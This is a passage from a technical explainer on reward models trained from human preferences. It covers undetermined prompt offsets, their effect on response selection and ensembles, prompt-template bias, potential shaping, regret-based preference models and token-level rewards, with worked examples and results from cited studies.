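Some of the offset looks like error. When the researchers split single-turn prompts by length, every released reward model gave lower average scores to the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings barely differed between the halves. None of these experiments isolates the effect of initialisation, so only the algebra supports that explanation.

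### Selecting responses from many prompts

The offset can decide which responses a developer keeps. In the earlier example, the rewards were 2, 1 and 0 for A1, A2 and A3, and 1.5 and 0.5 for B1 and B2. Suppose the developer keeps the two highest-scoring responses out of all five:

| Offset added to B's rewards | Responses kept |
|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | A1 and A2 |
| Between −0.5 and 1.5 | A1 and B1 |
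| Above 1.5 | B1 and B2 |

All these rewards have the same loss. Selecting responses by the original reward r keeps one from each prompt, while selecting by r′, which adds 5 to the scores for prompt B, keeps both of B's. The offset also changes how many responses pass a fixed score threshold. At a threshold of 1.2, A1 and B1 pass under r, and A1, B1 and B2 pass under r′.

*Poolwise* measures the quality of such selections with labels that the reward model did not produce. Its main test uses 378 prompts, with four responses each, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one person rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scores all 1,512 responses, and the result is the average human rating of the 454 that score highest (the top 30%).

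The researchers first measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, this share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models but about zero (−0.01) for the human ratings. The human share doesn't prove that people see no differences between prompts, because HelpSteer2's raters judged the responses to a prompt one after another and may have graded them relative to each other. On HelpSteer, where the ratings were independent, the human share was 0.26, still below the 0.45 to 0.65 of the 18 scoring models tested. The share also doesn't measure whether the differences are useful, since an offset can raise or lower it without improving the selection.

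A more direct test is to remove the prompt-level differences and see whether selection gets worse. The researchers sampled twelve reference responses to each prompt from two small language models and subtracted their average score from every candidate's score. This *reference centring* cancels any prompt offset and leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. It made the selection worse for all six models:

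| Reward model | Training labels | Share of selected responses replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 50% | −0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

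The change in average rating is the share of responses replaced times the average rating of the responses that enter minus that of the responses that leave. In the top row, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Selecting by the original scores gives average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, random selection gives 2.83, and the best possible selection gives 3.73.

Rating labels constrain the offset and, as expected, the models trained on them have informative levels. The results for models trained on pairs are more surprising. Some of these models may have seen HelpSteer's ratings in some form, but the Tulu model's documentation lists neither HelpSteer nor HelpSteer2 among its training data, and centring still reduced its performance by 0.148 points.

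### How an unidentified term can be informative

Pairwise preference data identify the centred score, because centring cancels any prompt offset. The raw score selects better responses than the centred score, even though it includes an offset that the data do not determine.

This is possible because the selection is meant to find responses with high absolute ratings, while the centred score measures a response's advantage over its references. Suppose every response to an easy question deserves a 4, while on a hard question the references deserve a 1 and one candidate deserves a 2. The centred score ranks that candidate above all the answers to the easy question. Centring shifted the selection in this direction in the experiment. When the prompts are split into three equal groups by how highly people rated their candidates, the top group lost 29 to 102 places in the selection and the bottom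 group gained 28 to 91.

The prompt offset that training finds can be close to the true one if the network's other tendencies favor it, even though other offsets would fit the data equally well. For example, a network that learns from pairs that factual errors are bad will probably give a low average reward to a prompt whose responses are all full of errors. That average is based on labels from other prompts and an assumption that errors matter equally for every prompt. The assumption may be reasonable, but more comparisons within prompts cannot test it.

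The informative part seems to depend on the network reading the prompt with the response. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58, but at only −0.03 to 0.15 when a fixed instruction replaced the prompt. These figures partly reflect how well the models judge individual responses, because both averages use the same responses. When the researchers took the two averages from different responses to each prompt, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. That is fairly high, given that human ratings of different responses to the same prompt correlated at only 0.38.

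The same test on Reddit posts, using votes as the human measure, gave 0.00 to 0.09, against 0.54 for the votes themselves. Votes partly measure how many people saw a post, information no reward model could have, but the result shows that the offset is not informative for every purpose. The offset is also far from perfect on HelpSteer, where *Poolwise* calculates that a better allocation of places among prompts could raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing any ranking within a prompt. Correcting the rankings would then add at most 0.055.

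Centring also hurt selection on two tasks that did not use helpfulness ratings. In the first, a program checked whether responses followed instructions, and the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. In the second, news summarisation, the amount of important content in the selected summaries fell slightly for five of the six models.

### Training the level directly

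Because raw and centred scores come from the same network, those experiments can't show whether a better offset would help. The researchers therefore trained new models on HelpSteer's ratings. For one prompt with rewards r_j and ratings h_j, the usual squared error splits into two parts:

average of (r_j − h_j)² = error within the prompt + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where r̄ and h̄ are the average reward and the average rating. If the ratings are 4 and 2 and the rewards are 2 and 0, the model has the gap right and the level wrong by 2, so the error within the prompt is 0 and the other term is 4. The researchers trained some models with both terms, some with each h̄ swapped for another prompt's, and some without the second term. For a network with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five seeds, the results on new prompts were:

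| Target for the prompt's average | Accuracy on pairs within a prompt | Average rating of the selected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's average | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

Correct averages improved the selection by about 0.11 points, and a smaller network gave similar results. The models without a target for the average were slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt but selected worse sets. Standard benchmarks of reward models test only the ranking within prompts, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen a model that selects worse sets.

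A second set of models, trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, included ordinary Bradley–Terry models. A model trained on ratings selected responses 0.180 points better than a Bradley–Terry model. But when both chose the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, which could easily be due to chance, so almost all of the advantage came from comparing prompts. The Bradley–Terry models also varied more between seeds, from 2.97 to 3.11, compared with 3.20 to 3.26 for the models trained on ratings. One would expect this if the seed sets part of the offset, but the Bradley–Terry models' accuracy within prompts also varied more.

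Whether better selection leads to better language models is unknown. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned one model on data selected using raw scores and another on data selected using centred scores. Judges preferred neither, but neither clearly beat the original model, so the test could hardly have detected a difference between them.

Using a fixed score threshold is less reliable than keeping a fixed fraction of responses. A raw-score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The two datasets contain responses from different sources, so part of this change may reflect a real difference in quality, but a developer can't tell how much from the scores alone.

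### Combining several reward models

Developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that different models make different mistakes. Taking the minimum is cautious, because a low score from any one model gives the response a low combined score. Taking the median protects against a single outlier. Both rules fail if the models have different offsets, even when all the responses answer the same prompt.

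Suppose one model gives B1 and B2 rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0 and 2. The minimum is 0 for B1 and 0.5 for B2, so B2 ranks higher. Adding 5 to both of the second model's rewards doesn't change its preferences, but the minimum is now 1.5 for B1 and 0.5 for B2, so B1 ranks higher. If the offsets differ enough, the minimum always comes from the model with the lower level on that prompt, and it no longer serves as a sceptical estimate. The median of three models similarly comes from the one with the middle level. Averaging is safe here because the average of several prompt offsets is also a prompt offset.

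Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, who trained 25 reward models for each task to study such combinations, prevent this with a penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each labelled pair:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²,

where η is a small positive number. (They write the objective as something to maximise but print the penalty with a plus sign. It has to be subtracted there to have the intended effect.)

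For a prompt with one labelled pair, the penalty sets the offset without affecting the gap. B1 and B2 get rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, whether training without the penalty would have led to r or r′. When a prompt has more responses, one offset generally cannot make the rewards in every labelled pair sum to zero. If labellers compare all pairs in prompt A equally often, the best offset gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the rewards of A1 and A2 still sum to 1. The penalty can then fall further only if the gaps shrink, which is a reason to keep η small.

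The penalty gives all the models the same convention, which is enough for taking a minimum or median across them. It doesn't indicate which prompts have better responses, because it pulls the average reward of each prompt's labelled pairs towards zero. It also applies only to the training data, so the models' levels could differ again on new prompts.

### When the offset attaches to a format

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a network is unlikely to learn the offset as a function of the prompt alone, because it takes the prompt and response as a single text input. If every training response to requests for a technical article is a technical article, the network can attach the extra reward to that format instead of to the request. Wang, Shi and colleagues call this *prompt-template bias*.

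A feature of the response's format and a true prompt offset are indistinguishable on the training data. Both responses in every training pair have the same format, so a feature that marks technical articles cancels when their rewards are compared, and its weight can take any value, just like the weight of a feature of the prompt alone. The weight matters when a policy answers a request for an advertisement with a technical article. A large weight can then make the article score higher than an advertisement written for the same prompt. A true prompt offset can't change this comparison because it adds the same amount to both rewards.

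For example, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 prompt–response pairs covering 20 formats, then used it to score responses in several formats to a request for a catchy advertising phrase about healthy eating. A technical article about a "smart health plate" scored −3.01, higher than an actual advertisement at −3.15. Reinforcement learning on such a reward would push the policy towards technical articles whatever the user requests.

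Their remedy adds a second output, C(x), which the network computes from the prompt before it reads the response, and a penalty:

η_c · [(r(x, y_w) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_l) − C(x))²].

With C(x) subtracted from the reward during reinforcement learning, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76, and average scores differed less between formats.

It is not clear why the method works. Adding the same number to both rewards and to C(x) leaves the penalty unchanged, so the new loss, like the old one, doesn't determine the offset. If C(x) could match each pair's average exactly, the penalty would apply only to the gap between the two rewards. The later subtraction can't change the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the better ranking must come from the penalty's effect on training. Perhaps it helps that C(x) is a simple linear output, which favours rewards whose averages are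 easy to predict from the prompt.

The other results were mixed. The trained language model scored about two points higher than one trained with ordinary RLHF on a reading-comprehension test and a truthfulness test, about the same on a test of general knowledge, and slightly lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. A version that also corrects for length did better in conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that responses in an unexpected format will be ranked correctly.

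Ordinary comparisons could answer the question if labellers saw an article and an advertisement written for the same prompt. Such comparisons can also determine a reward model's bias towards particular language models. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that some reward models overrate the responses of certain language models, and estimated a constant correction from human votes between models. This constant does not cancel, because people can compare two models' responses to the same prompt.

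### Labels that fix the level

To compare responses to different prompts, a developer needs either data that link the prompts or a convention that replaces the missing information:

| Remedy | What the level then means | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Centring penalty | Nothing, since labelled pairs average about zero on every prompt | Nobody will compare scores between prompts |
| Reference responses | How much better a response is than a reference model's | The reference model is equally good on all prompts |
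| Ratings | How highly people rate the response | Raters use one scale for all prompts |
| Satisfaction labels | How satisfied the user was | Users are equally easy to please on all prompts |
| Comparisons across prompts | Which of two responses to different prompts is better | People can judge this consistently |

More detailed preference labels don't identify the prompt offset. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), labellers can say that one response is "significantly better" or "slightly better" than another, but these grades still describe a reward difference within one prompt, so the offset cancels.

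**Reference responses** need no new labels. A developer can subtract an average or use the calibrated reward of Balashankar and colleagues, which is the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy. In the example, A1 gets 0.833 and B1 gets 0.75 under both r and r′, so a cutoff of 0.7 keeps both responses whichever reward is used. But when there are many possible responses and no ties, the reference policy's calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The same cutoff then keeps 30% of its responses to each prompt, however good or bad they are, because the method removes real differences in quality between prompts along with the arbitrary level.

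The choice of reference model also affects the result. When *Poolwise* used references from only one of its two language models instead of both, the average rating of the selected responses changed by up to 0.09 points.

Ratings determine the offset because a wrong level increases the squared error. If raters gave the five responses scores of 2, 1, 0, 1.5 and 0.5, the reward r would have no error, while r′ would have an average squared error of 10. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on judgements of single responses can be combined without a centring penalty. However, the level these models learn is only as reliable as the raters are consistent, and the near-zero share of variation between prompts in HelpSteer2 suggests that some rating procedures capture little information about the level.

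**Satisfaction labels** come from users' reactions in real conversations. *WildReward* (2026) sorts these reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and fits a reward model by ordinal regression, which places each response on a scale with cut-offs between the levels. The cut-offs are the same for every prompt, so an arbitrary offset would make the predictions worse. This approach uses reactions that users give anyway, but someone with a difficult problem may be dissatisfied with even the best possible answer. In *Poolwise*'s test, the responses this model selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models. On this dataset, training for comparability between prompts gave no visible advantage over the offsets that other models had learned by accident or from ratings.

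**Comparisons across prompts** directly connect the separate parts of the comparison graph. In the example, having enough labellers compare a single pair, A1 and B1, would distinguish r from r′. Under r, A1's reward minus B1's is 0.5, so 62% of labellers should choose A1. Under r′, the difference is −4.5, so 1% should.

Sun and colleagues propose such comparisons for another reason. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, so labellers should make fewer mistakes. In the earlier setting, labellers order 67.5% of pairs from the same prompt correctly. They order 72.5% of pairs from different prompts correctly if average quality varies as much across prompts as quality does across responses to one prompt.

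In experiments with six language models and two datasets, 40,000 labels on random pairs of responses to different prompts produced better reward models than the same number of labels on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. It mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses, which differ a lot in quality.

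These results don't show that the learned offsets were correct. Sun and colleagues tested each reward model by letting it choose among 500 responses to the same prompt, so the offsets couldn't affect its choice. Their labels also came from another reward model, whose own offsets may be arbitrary and would carry over to the new one.

Human labellers would have offsets of a different kind. To judge whether a good poem is better than a mediocre bug fix, they need to know whether "better" refers to how well each response meets its request, how useful it is, or how much it would teach a model in training. Each meaning leads to different choices and so to a different offset. The developer has to choose a meaning before collecting the labels, based on what the scores are for.

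## Comparing sequences of actions, and potential shaping

So far, each response has counted as a single action with a single reward. In robotics and games, where Christiano and colleagues first applied the method, an agent takes many actions in a row and the reward model scores every step. People compare whole sequences or clips from them, so their choices depend on sums of step rewards. Different step rewards can have the same sums, so the equivalence class also includes reward functions that divide the same total differently among the steps.

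### States, steps and returns

A *state* is the situation in which an agent acts, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. Taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′, possibly at random, and this step earns a reward r(s, a, s′). A *trajectory* runs from a start state to the end of the task, and a *fragment* is a part of one. The *return* of either is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r_t is the reward of step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the Bradley–Terry model for sequences, the probability of a choice is the logistic function of the difference between two returns.

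*Potential shaping* changes the step rewards in a way that nearly cancels in the return. One picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 at the end of the task, and replaces each reward by

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The step into a state adds its potential, and the step out subtracts it again with the same discount. Over n steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

change in return = γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

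For a complete trajectory, the first term is zero because Φ is zero at the end. (If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term shrinks to zero.) The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever happens after s₀.

Suppose a task has a start state S, two middle states M and N, and an end state E. Let γ be 1, and put a potential of 3 on M and 0 everywhere else:

| Route | Original step rewards | Shaped step rewards | Return under both |
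|---|---|---|---|
| S → M → E | 1, then 0 | 4, then −3 | 1 |
| S → N → E | 0, then 2 | 0, then 2 | 2 |

Under either reward, 73.1% of labellers prefer the route through N. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards on the route through M would be 3.7 and −3, and the return would still be 3.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.

Shaping also preserves the best policy. It changes the expected return from any state s by −Φ(s) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds with a KL penalty, since the penalty doesn't depend on the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this invariance in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplying by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look best.

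They were interested in shaping as a way to speed up learning, by rewarding an agent for progress before it reaches its goal. But if an agent earns 1 for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect rewards forever by going back and forth. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), preventing this in undiscounted tasks requires the added rewards to sum to zero around every loop, just as log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In both cases, the value for a step or pair is the difference between numbers assigned to its two states or items.

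### What comparisons of sequences determine

How much of this freedom remains depends on which sequences people compare. Skalse and colleagues work this out for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited labels and a known discount factor.

If people compare all possible fragments with Bradley–Terry noise, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The proof compares a one-step fragment with an empty one. The empty fragment has a return of 0, so the log-odds of choosing the step over it equal the step's reward. If 73.1% of labellers prefer the step from S to M to the empty fragment, the step's reward is 1, which rules out the shaped value of 4. Only the rewards of steps that can never occur remain undetermined. Showing someone an empty clip would be odd in practice, but much of this result depends on that comparison.

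Complete trajectories reveal less. One can compare each of them with a single reference trajectory, which gives all returns up to one shared constant k. Shaping with the same potential k at every start state changes all returns by −k, so these comparisons can't detect it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, among steps the agent can reach, there is no other freedom. Suppose that two rewards give returns G and G′ that differ by k on every complete trajectory. Take two trajectories that share a beginning and then continue differently from state s. The shared part contributes equally to both differences, so the two continuations must also change by the same amount, which we can call Φ(s):

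G′(continuation from s) = G(continuation from s) − Φ(s).

A step's reward is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′. If the return from each state s changes by −Φ(s), the step's reward becomes r(s, a, s′) − Φ(s) + γΦ(s′), which is potential shaping. Steps that no trajectory from a start state can reach can also have any reward, since they never contribute to a return.

Without noise, choices contain even less information, because noise reveals the size of a difference. Noiseless comparisons of fragments show the order of the step rewards and which are positive, zero or negative. Whether they show more depends on the environment. If one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, taking the first action twice ties with taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. But if only one step in the task has a non-zero reward, any reward of the same sign would fit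 that step. For noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that scaling and equal-start shaping are always undetectable and that other changes are also undetectable in some environments, but they don't give a full list of those changes.

This loss can change the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal probability. Noiseless labellers rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 11 or 9. The risky action's expected value is 0.5 if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the data don't determine whether to take it.

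A second example from the paper involves no chance events. Suppose ending a task immediately gives a reward of −3, while a two-step detour gives −1 per step. The detour is better, with a total of −2. If each of its steps gave −2 instead, the total would be −4 and ending immediately would be better. Noiseless labellers who see one step at a time rank a single detour step above the immediate ending in both cases.

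### Prompt offsets as potentials

In the theorem on complete trajectories, the potential must be equal at all start states because people can compare trajectories with different starts. Language-model data have no such comparisons. If people compare only trajectories with the same start, each start state s₀ has its own reference trajectory and its own unknown constant k(s₀). The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the potential can also take any value at each start state.

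These start potentials are the prompt offsets, up to sign. If the prompt is the start state and the whole response is one action that ends the task, shaping turns r(x, y) into r(x, y) − Φ(x), so C(x) = −Φ(x). In the earlier example, r′ added 5 to both rewards for prompt B, which is shaping with a potential of −5 on B.

| Comparisons, with unlimited labels | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Noisy, all fragments, including empty ones | Impossible steps |
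| Noisy, complete trajectories | Shaping with equal start potentials; unreachable steps |
| Noisy, complete trajectories from the same start | Any shaping; unreachable steps |
| Noiseless, all fragments | Impossible steps; at least the scale, at most any increasing change that keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless, complete trajectories | At least the scale, equal-start shaping and unreachable steps |

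Any of the first three is enough to find the best policy in the environment where people made the comparisons. If the environment changes, steps that were once impossible or unreachable may start to matter.

### Constants and discount factors

The first row gives limited reassurance because real datasets usually contain fragments of the same length. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step then adds the same amount to both returns, which cancels when they are compared. Knox and colleagues point out that this constant can reverse the goal of a task.

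An agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal does best by taking the shortest path, since a three-step route returns −3 and a ten-step route returns −10. If we add 2 to every step, the same routes return 3 and 10, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Yet any two clips of equal length have the same difference in return under both rewards, so no number of labels on such clips can distinguish the two rewards.

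If every trajectory from a given state has the same length, the constant is harmless. In a discounted task that never ends, it is a case of potential shaping, since a potential of k on every state adds (γ − 1)k to each step. This equivalence fails if the task can end at different times, because the potential must be zero at the end. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on fragments is consistent with this because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths. Even without an empty fragment, comparing a one-step fragment with a two-step one would determine the constant, provided that people judge fragments by summing their rewards.

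Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often make every run of a task the same length. Another remedy is to pad any clip that extends past the end of a run with steps that earn exactly 0, so that clips of equal length can contain different numbers of real steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding 50 synthetically labelled pairs designed to counter the constant led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset tested.

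One-step clips also give no information about the discount factor γ, because γ affects only the second reward onwards. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or 0 now and 2 on the next step. Waiting is worth 1.8 if γ is 0.9 but only 0.8 if γ is 0.4, so the best choice depends on γ. Labels on single steps can determine all three rewards without determining which choice is best. Longer clips contain information about γ because they combine rewards with different discounts. Language-model developers typically collect labels on single responses, so they have to choose γ themselves when they extend the reward to whole conversations.

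### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People may not judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

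They propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return of taking action a and then acting optimally. The *advantage* of an action is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

An action's optimal advantage is 0 if it is a best action and negative otherwise. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages, and the probability of preferring one clip to another is the logistic function of how much lower its regret is than the other's. When transitions are deterministic and γ is 1, regret can also be written as V*(first state) − (sum of rewards + V*(last state)), which accounts for where the clip starts and ends.

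The two models can make opposite predictions, as they do for the first steps in the small task above. The step to M earns 1 and the step to N earns 0, so under the sum-of-rewards model, 73.1% prefer the step to M. But M leads to a return of 1 and N to a return of 2, so the step to M has an advantage of −1 and the step to N an advantage of 0. Under the regret model, 73.1% therefore prefer the step to N.

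Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based choices identify the set of optimal policies, even if the discount factor is unknown and the labels have no noise. The highest-ranked clips are exactly those with zero regret, and their actions are the optimal ones. Knox and colleagues call the regret-based model identifiable, but it identifies the optimal policies, not the reward. Potential shaping shifts Q* and V* equally, so advantages are the same under every shaped reward. Regret-based labels on fragments therefore leave more of the reward undetermined than sum-based labels do, but the undetermined part doesn't affect the best policy. Sum-based labels on clips of equal length leave one constant undetermined, and that constant does affect the best policy.

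Which model is right depends on how people choose between clips. Knox and colleagues collected choices from online workers about clips of a delivery game on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and running into a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted those choices better, and rewards learned with it led to better policies. But it assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which will be less true in tasks where they lack expertise. For example, someone who can't play chess may judge a clip only by which pieces were captured.

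If two complete trajectories start in the same state and transitions are deterministic, it doesn't matter whether preferences are modeled by regret or by return. V* at the start is the same for both trajectories and V* at the end is zero, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in return.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge regret but developers fit a reward model that assumes sums of rewards, the model will learn the advantage function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens when developers then train a policy on it. With certain outcomes and γ = 1,

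A*(s, a) = r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

which is the true reward after shaping with the potential V*. The mistake therefore preserves the best policies. It can even help: in the small task, the fitted "rewards" would be −1 for the step to M and 0 for all the others, so an agent could find the best route without looking ahead. Across 100 simulated tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with a fitted advantage function than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the sum-of-rewards model works well in practice despite describing people poorly.

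Problems arise when the fit is inexact. A true advantage function has a maximum of exactly 0 in every state, but under a model based on sums of rewards, adding any constant to the function leaves the fit unchanged. An agent with no discounting will then circle forever if the fitted values around some loop sum to more than zero, even if it should finish. If every loop sums to less than zero, the agent will finish even when it should continue.

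To test this, Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the same fitted function in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. One trained a policy to maximise the function's sum, and the other took the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that adding a constant to the function doesn't change. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better in 73 of them. Padding the clips with zero-reward steps brought the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, but not to 0.

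### Rewards for single tokens

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a response is a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the task ends when the model emits an end marker. When labelers compare whole responses to the same prompt, they are comparing complete trajectories from the same start. By the argument above, their labels can't distinguish between token rewards that differ only by potential shaping, where the potential can take any value at each partial response.

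Suppose the three responses to prompt A have two tokens each. A1 and A2 both begin with the token u, and A3 begins with v. With γ = 1, the following token rewards all fit the same labels:

| Token | All reward at the end | Change in expected reward | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1.5 | 0.311 |
| Second token of A1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.380 |
| Second token of A2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.620 |
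| v | 0 | 0 | −1.309 |
| Second token of A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for A1, A2, A3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.691, −0.309, −1.309 |

The second token of A2 has a reward of 1 in one column and -0.5 in the next, so the labels don't identify whether its reward is positive or negative. They do identify how it compares with the alternative at the same point, the second token of A1. It is worth 1 less than that token in all three columns.

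The first column shows the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores only the finished response. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) notes that a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses doesn't describe preferences between partial ones. Scoring a partial response therefore requires a further assumption, and each of the other two columns is based on one.

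**Direct preference optimisation.** The third column is the token-level version of DPO, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive. They start from the KL-regularised optimum π* and show that, for each token a after the partial response s,

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where V* is the best achievable expected reward minus the KL penalty. This is potential shaping again, with V* as the potential. Adding up the tokens of a response gives its total reward minus V*(prompt). For two responses to the same prompt, V*(prompt) cancels, just as Z(x) did when DPO treated the response as a single action. The two are in fact the same offset, since V*(prompt) = β log Z(x).

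The table uses β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. V* is 1.309 at the prompt and 1.620 after u. The token u scores 1.620 − 1.309 = 0.311 because it keeps both of the better responses available. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rewrites Bradley–Terry for whole responses as a sum of token advantages, which makes the link to the regret model explicit.

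Rafailov and colleagues prove that every equivalence class of token rewards contains one that a language model can represent in this way. DPO can therefore learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward from comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt. They also took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. A DPO-trained model's token scores changed markedly at the incorrect words and hardly at all elsewhere. This is one qualitative example, but it fits the theory. Preference labels identify a token's advantage over other tokens at the same point, though not its reward, and a factual error has a large negative advantage.

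Such scores also help guide a search among partial responses, which a reward given only at the end cannot do. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Wider searches produced overlong summaries that won less often.

An ordinary reward model outputs a number after every token, but its loss uses only the last one, so nothing ties the earlier numbers to people's preferences. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) found that, with ordinary reward models, the response with the higher score at the halfway point was the eventual winner only 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

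Nikulkov's method, *temporally coherent reward modelling*, adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. One is the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between each score and the next. Both penalties adjust only the earlier score, so they don't pull the final score towards the intermediate ones. Because the mean minimises the average squared distance to a set of outcomes, each intermediate score approaches the expected final reward, given the response so far.

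In the example, if u leads to A1 and A2 equally often, the score after u is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The second column lists the change in score at each token, starting from 0, which amounts to shaping with the expected reward as the potential. These changes depend on the policy that writes the rest of the response. If u led to A1 90% of the time, the score after u would be 1.9, and the second token of A2 would lose 0.9 instead of 0.5, even though no preference had changed. Nikulkov acknowledges that the score predicts the outcome rather than measuring the quality of the partial response itself.

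With the penalties, halfway accuracy rose to 88.9% for the largest model tested (32 billion parameters), and final accuracy stayed about the same (93.6% against 93.5%). The gains were uneven, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 57.6%. DPO-style token scores did better halfway on the smaller models, at 74% to 78%, but were several points worse on complete responses. When a response listed Fibonacci numbers and gave 10 instead of 8, the new model's score dropped sharply at the error, while an ordinary model's score was noisy throughout. In further tests, the intermediate scores were only approximately equal to the expected reward.

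The method also scored 44.9 on a standard benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning, slightly above the best comparable method without step labels. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. The comparison is uneven because the models differ in size, but step labels do supply information that outcome labels don't.

Developers may also add shaping deliberately to give feedback during a response. *Length Value Model* (2026) suggests a potential based on a network that models response length. Because the added terms cancel, they would not reward a response for being short. The guarantee requires that the reward and the shaping term use the same discount factor and that the potential stay fixed during training, so it no longer applies directly if developers update the potential along with the policy.

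### Conversations

The missing information does not affect the optimal policy within one response, but it can in a conversation, because an earlier reply influences what the user asks next.

Suppose a user begins with prompt P, to which the model can give reply P1, with a reward of 1, or P2, with a reward of 0. After P1 the user asks prompt A, and after P2 the user asks prompt B. Labellers compare replies turn by turn: P1 with P2, the replies to A with one another, and the replies to B with one another. As before, r and r′ fit these comparisons equally well, and r′ adds 5 to both replies to B. With γ = 1, the best conversation after each first reply has a total reward of:

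| Conversation | Total under r | Total under r′ |
|---|---|---|
| P1, then A1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| P2, then B1 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 6.5 = 6.5 |

A policy that maximises the total chooses P1 under r and P2 under r′. The best reply to P therefore depends on an offset that the labels don't determine. The best reply changes when B's offset exceeds A's by more than 1.5.

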